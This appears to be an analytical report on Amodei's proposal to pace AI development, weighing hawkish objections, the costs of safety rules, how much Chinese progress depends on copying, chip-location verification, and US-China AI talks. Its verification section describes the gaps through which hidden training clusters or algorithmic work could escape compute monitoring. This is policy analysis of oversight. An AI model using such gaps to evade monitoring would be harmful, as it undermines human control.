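He thinks the pause first proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could hardly act by themselves or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that if developers delayed critical levels of AI capability by a year or two and spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger.

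Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean that companies stop training models. They would take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has committed itself to this step alone.
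2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wants to hold China back in the meantime. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He largely repeats Anthropic's May proposals for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. He predicts these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

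China could retaliate against the measures Amodei recommends, which may make them hard to carry out. China supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones and many components for American data centres, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington therefore "has to tread carefully".

### Has Amodei abandoned the entente strategy?

Amodei has given up only one part of the original entente strategy, the plan to scale up quickly. Anthropic was still calling for a "commanding lead" in May 2026, and The Decoder described Amodei's June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China", and accuses him of promoting an AI Cold War while denying it.

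The plan is better described as an early application of the entente strategy. Amodei had always wanted a lead so that democracies would have time to be careful, but in 2025 he imagined using six months of a two-year lead. He now wants to start using a lead of about six and a half months, and hopes to gain a year or two of extra time. That is possible only if the lead grows considerably or China slows down too.

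Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating American leadership in it as a source of safety. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, Bauschard asks, why assume that the United States will still control it? Amodei can answer that this risk is his reason for slowing down. That answer is consistent, but the value of an American lead then depends on whether developers use the extra time well.

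### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Five days after Amodei's essay appeared, Thiessen replied in The Washington Post that the real threat was that Americans would "panic, hit the brakes" and lose to China. He compares the proposal to the old campaign for a nuclear freeze and relies on Brose's claim that a country that loses its lead in AI might never regain it. Brose wants the country to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" but rules out slowing down, which leaves only precautions that cause no delay.

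Trump agreed with the hawks, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). He also called efforts to make his administration slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

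Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by owning the open-weight models on which everyone else builds or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model are hard to reconcile with weights that anyone can download and change. If American companies stopped publishing weights, developers in poorer countries would build on Chinese models instead. They are already doing so, and Leavy reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

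Aschenbrenner adds that even if China started from a stolen American system, it might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions and so going through an intelligence explosion faster.

These writers sometimes attack a stronger proposal than Amodei's, which did not call for a freeze. Leavy's two goals also conflict, because an American model that anyone can download would help Chinese developers work toward superintelligence. But the main objection largely applies whether companies freeze development or only pace it, because any slowdown that China does not share reduces the American lead.

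A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that AI will reach a critical level after 12 more months of ordinary American progress and that China is six and a half months behind, so that it needs 18.5 months. To gain an extra year for safety, American companies would have to halve their pace and arrive after 24 months. If China kept its ordinary pace, it would arrive five and a half months before them. To stay behind, it would have to slow to less than

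18.5 / 24 ≈ 77%

of its ordinary pace. For two extra years, the figure is 51%. A delay of six months would leave the United States narrowly ahead even if China did not slow down at all.

The hawks are therefore right that a long American slowdown would hand China the lead if China kept its current pace. Their critics can reply that most of the safety rules under discussion would not cause a long delay, that China's pace would change, or that China might agree to slow down too.

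### What safety rules cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. These laws require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

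Alexander based his estimate of testing costs on two non-profits that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He guessed that a large company might pay $25 million for the same work. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in all. He allowed another 1% for external safety audits and location checks on chips, which he saw as the next likely demands. Together, these costs would reduce a 10 to 1 American advantage in compute to about 9.8 to 1.

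In time, the loss is tiny. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold fall in costs each year, an extra 2% is worth

ln 1.02 / ln 4 ≈ 0.014 years

or about five days. Alexander compares this with chip policy, using forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling it would add 10 times as much, and with generous chip sales only about twice as much. If the first two ratios persisted, smuggling alone would cost the United States almost ten months by the same conversion. He finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, such as Sacks, are in favour of selling it chips.

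He also thinks that some safety rules could help the United States compete. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased weights, which could help keep Chinese spies out. Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead a panicked Congress to pass much harsher ones.

This is a convincing answer to companies that cite China to oppose ordinary regulation. It also applies to Amodei's first step, since embedded evaluators are a form of outside audit, but not to a deliberate slowdown of a year or two. Alexander admits that stricter rules could eventually matter, and that many small costs might add up. If ten rules each raised costs by 10%, training would cost about 2.6 times as much, and the delay would be roughly eight months, more than the current lead. His estimate of a one-to-two-year lead in models also looks too high compared with the later measurements.

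### Would Chinese companies slow down too?

Alexander observes that most advances made in one country soon reach the other, through ordinary diffusion or theft. An American slowdown would therefore leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

The size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Call that share *s*. If American progress falls to a fraction *p* of its ordinary pace, Chinese progress falls to

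1 − *s*(1 − *p*)

The table combines this with the earlier example, in which the critical level is 12 months of ordinary American progress away.

| Extra time for safety | American arrival | China stays behind if its pace is below | Share of Chinese progress that must come from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | after 18 months | 103% of its ordinary pace | none |
| 1 year | after 24 months | 77% | 46% |
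| 2 years | after 36 months | 51% | 73% |

Nobody has published a good estimate of *s*. American officials think it is large. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, according to KPBS. Chhabra's estimate of the lead without distillation also suggests a large share. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. An American slowdown would reduce the US lead more if the ministry is right than if the FBI is.

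The table makes a slowdown look somewhat safer than it would be, because Chinese companies could spend the first months catching up with existing models. They can distil only what American companies sell, so if the Americans slowed their training but kept releasing finished models, the slowdown would affect Chinese companies even later. Once they drew level, they would have to rely on their own research, but they would also have had more time to build chips. Copying makes it much easier to approach the leader than to overtake it. Dependence on American models probably makes a delay of several months safer than the hawks suggest, but it can't be relied on to protect the lead through a delay of two years.

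### Checking a mutual slowdown

If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead. Each would need to know that the other was complying, and compute is the most promising thing to monitor because the clusters that train advanced models are hard to hide.

American legislators have proposed tracking advanced AI chips to stop smuggling. At a June 2025 hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025), a sponsor of the Chip Security Act said it would require location verification on the chips and make American companies report any diversion they detected. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server with a reply that only that chip can sign. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Alexander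 notes that governments could use the same technology to monitor an international pause.

Such checks would leave several gaps:

- They work only on chips that have the feature. They would miss many chips already in China and would not cover Huawei's unless Beijing agreed to add it. If China stops buying American chips altogether, as Ding warned, monitoring through them will become useless there.
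- They show where a chip is, not what it is doing. The same cluster can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and inspectors would need reliable records from inside the data centre to tell the difference.
- They cannot detect better methods. Researchers could keep improving their algorithms with small experiments during a slowdown, then use the results all at once.

Amodei's evaluators could fill the second gap in the United States, and he calls their access the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. China would have to give evaluators similar access to its own companies, and each country would have to trust what the other's evaluators reported. Without that trust, each would want to send its own evaluators, and China's might learn the algorithmic secrets that premise 6 requires the United States to protect. Even sincere companies can miss things, as OpenAI at first missed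 the Hugging Face attack.

However, verification does not have to be perfect. The breakout formula implies that inspectors must find large secret projects quickly but can miss small ones, as long as the small ones progress more slowly than the treaty allows. That seems feasible while progress depends on huge clusters, but it would fail if better methods let a modest hidden cluster start an intelligence explosion. The best time for an agreement on large training runs is therefore well before AI can do most AI research, and by Amodei's account that time is running out.

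### Beijing's response

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

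Some of the criticism was about the plan itself. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Amodei could reply to Xiang that a stronger position would help the United States negotiate. But Chinese officials have little reason to help slow AI down if they expect the Americans to use the time to get further ahead.

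### The AI dialogue

China's government was still willing to discuss AI with the United States. The two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, places the talks just before Xi's visit to Washington. These were the first AI talks under the trade mechanism, but Daniel Remler, a former State Department official quoted by NDTV, had taken part in a US-China dialogue on AI two years earlier.

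On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Beijing kept its own term and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo used that phrase for the dialogue and wants the United Nations to have a central role in that governance. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

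The White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a warning. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

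These arrangements would be useful even if both countries kept developing AI as fast as they could. They would also give officials some practice in the information sharing that a stricter agreement would require. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. His view supports premise 5, at least for now.

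The next exchange was due by November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for an hour on 19 November, with chip controls still in dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without involving a person. According to a Chinese account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi also urged the two countries to keep AI under human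 control.

It is unclear whether officials held the planned separate session of the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI, but there was no public announcement of a new exchange on testing or of a working incident channel. Bessent also said that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

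Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have proposed a limit on the pace of AI development. Premise 5 is right that no agreement to slow down is available at present, but Trump does not want one, so it is unknown whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
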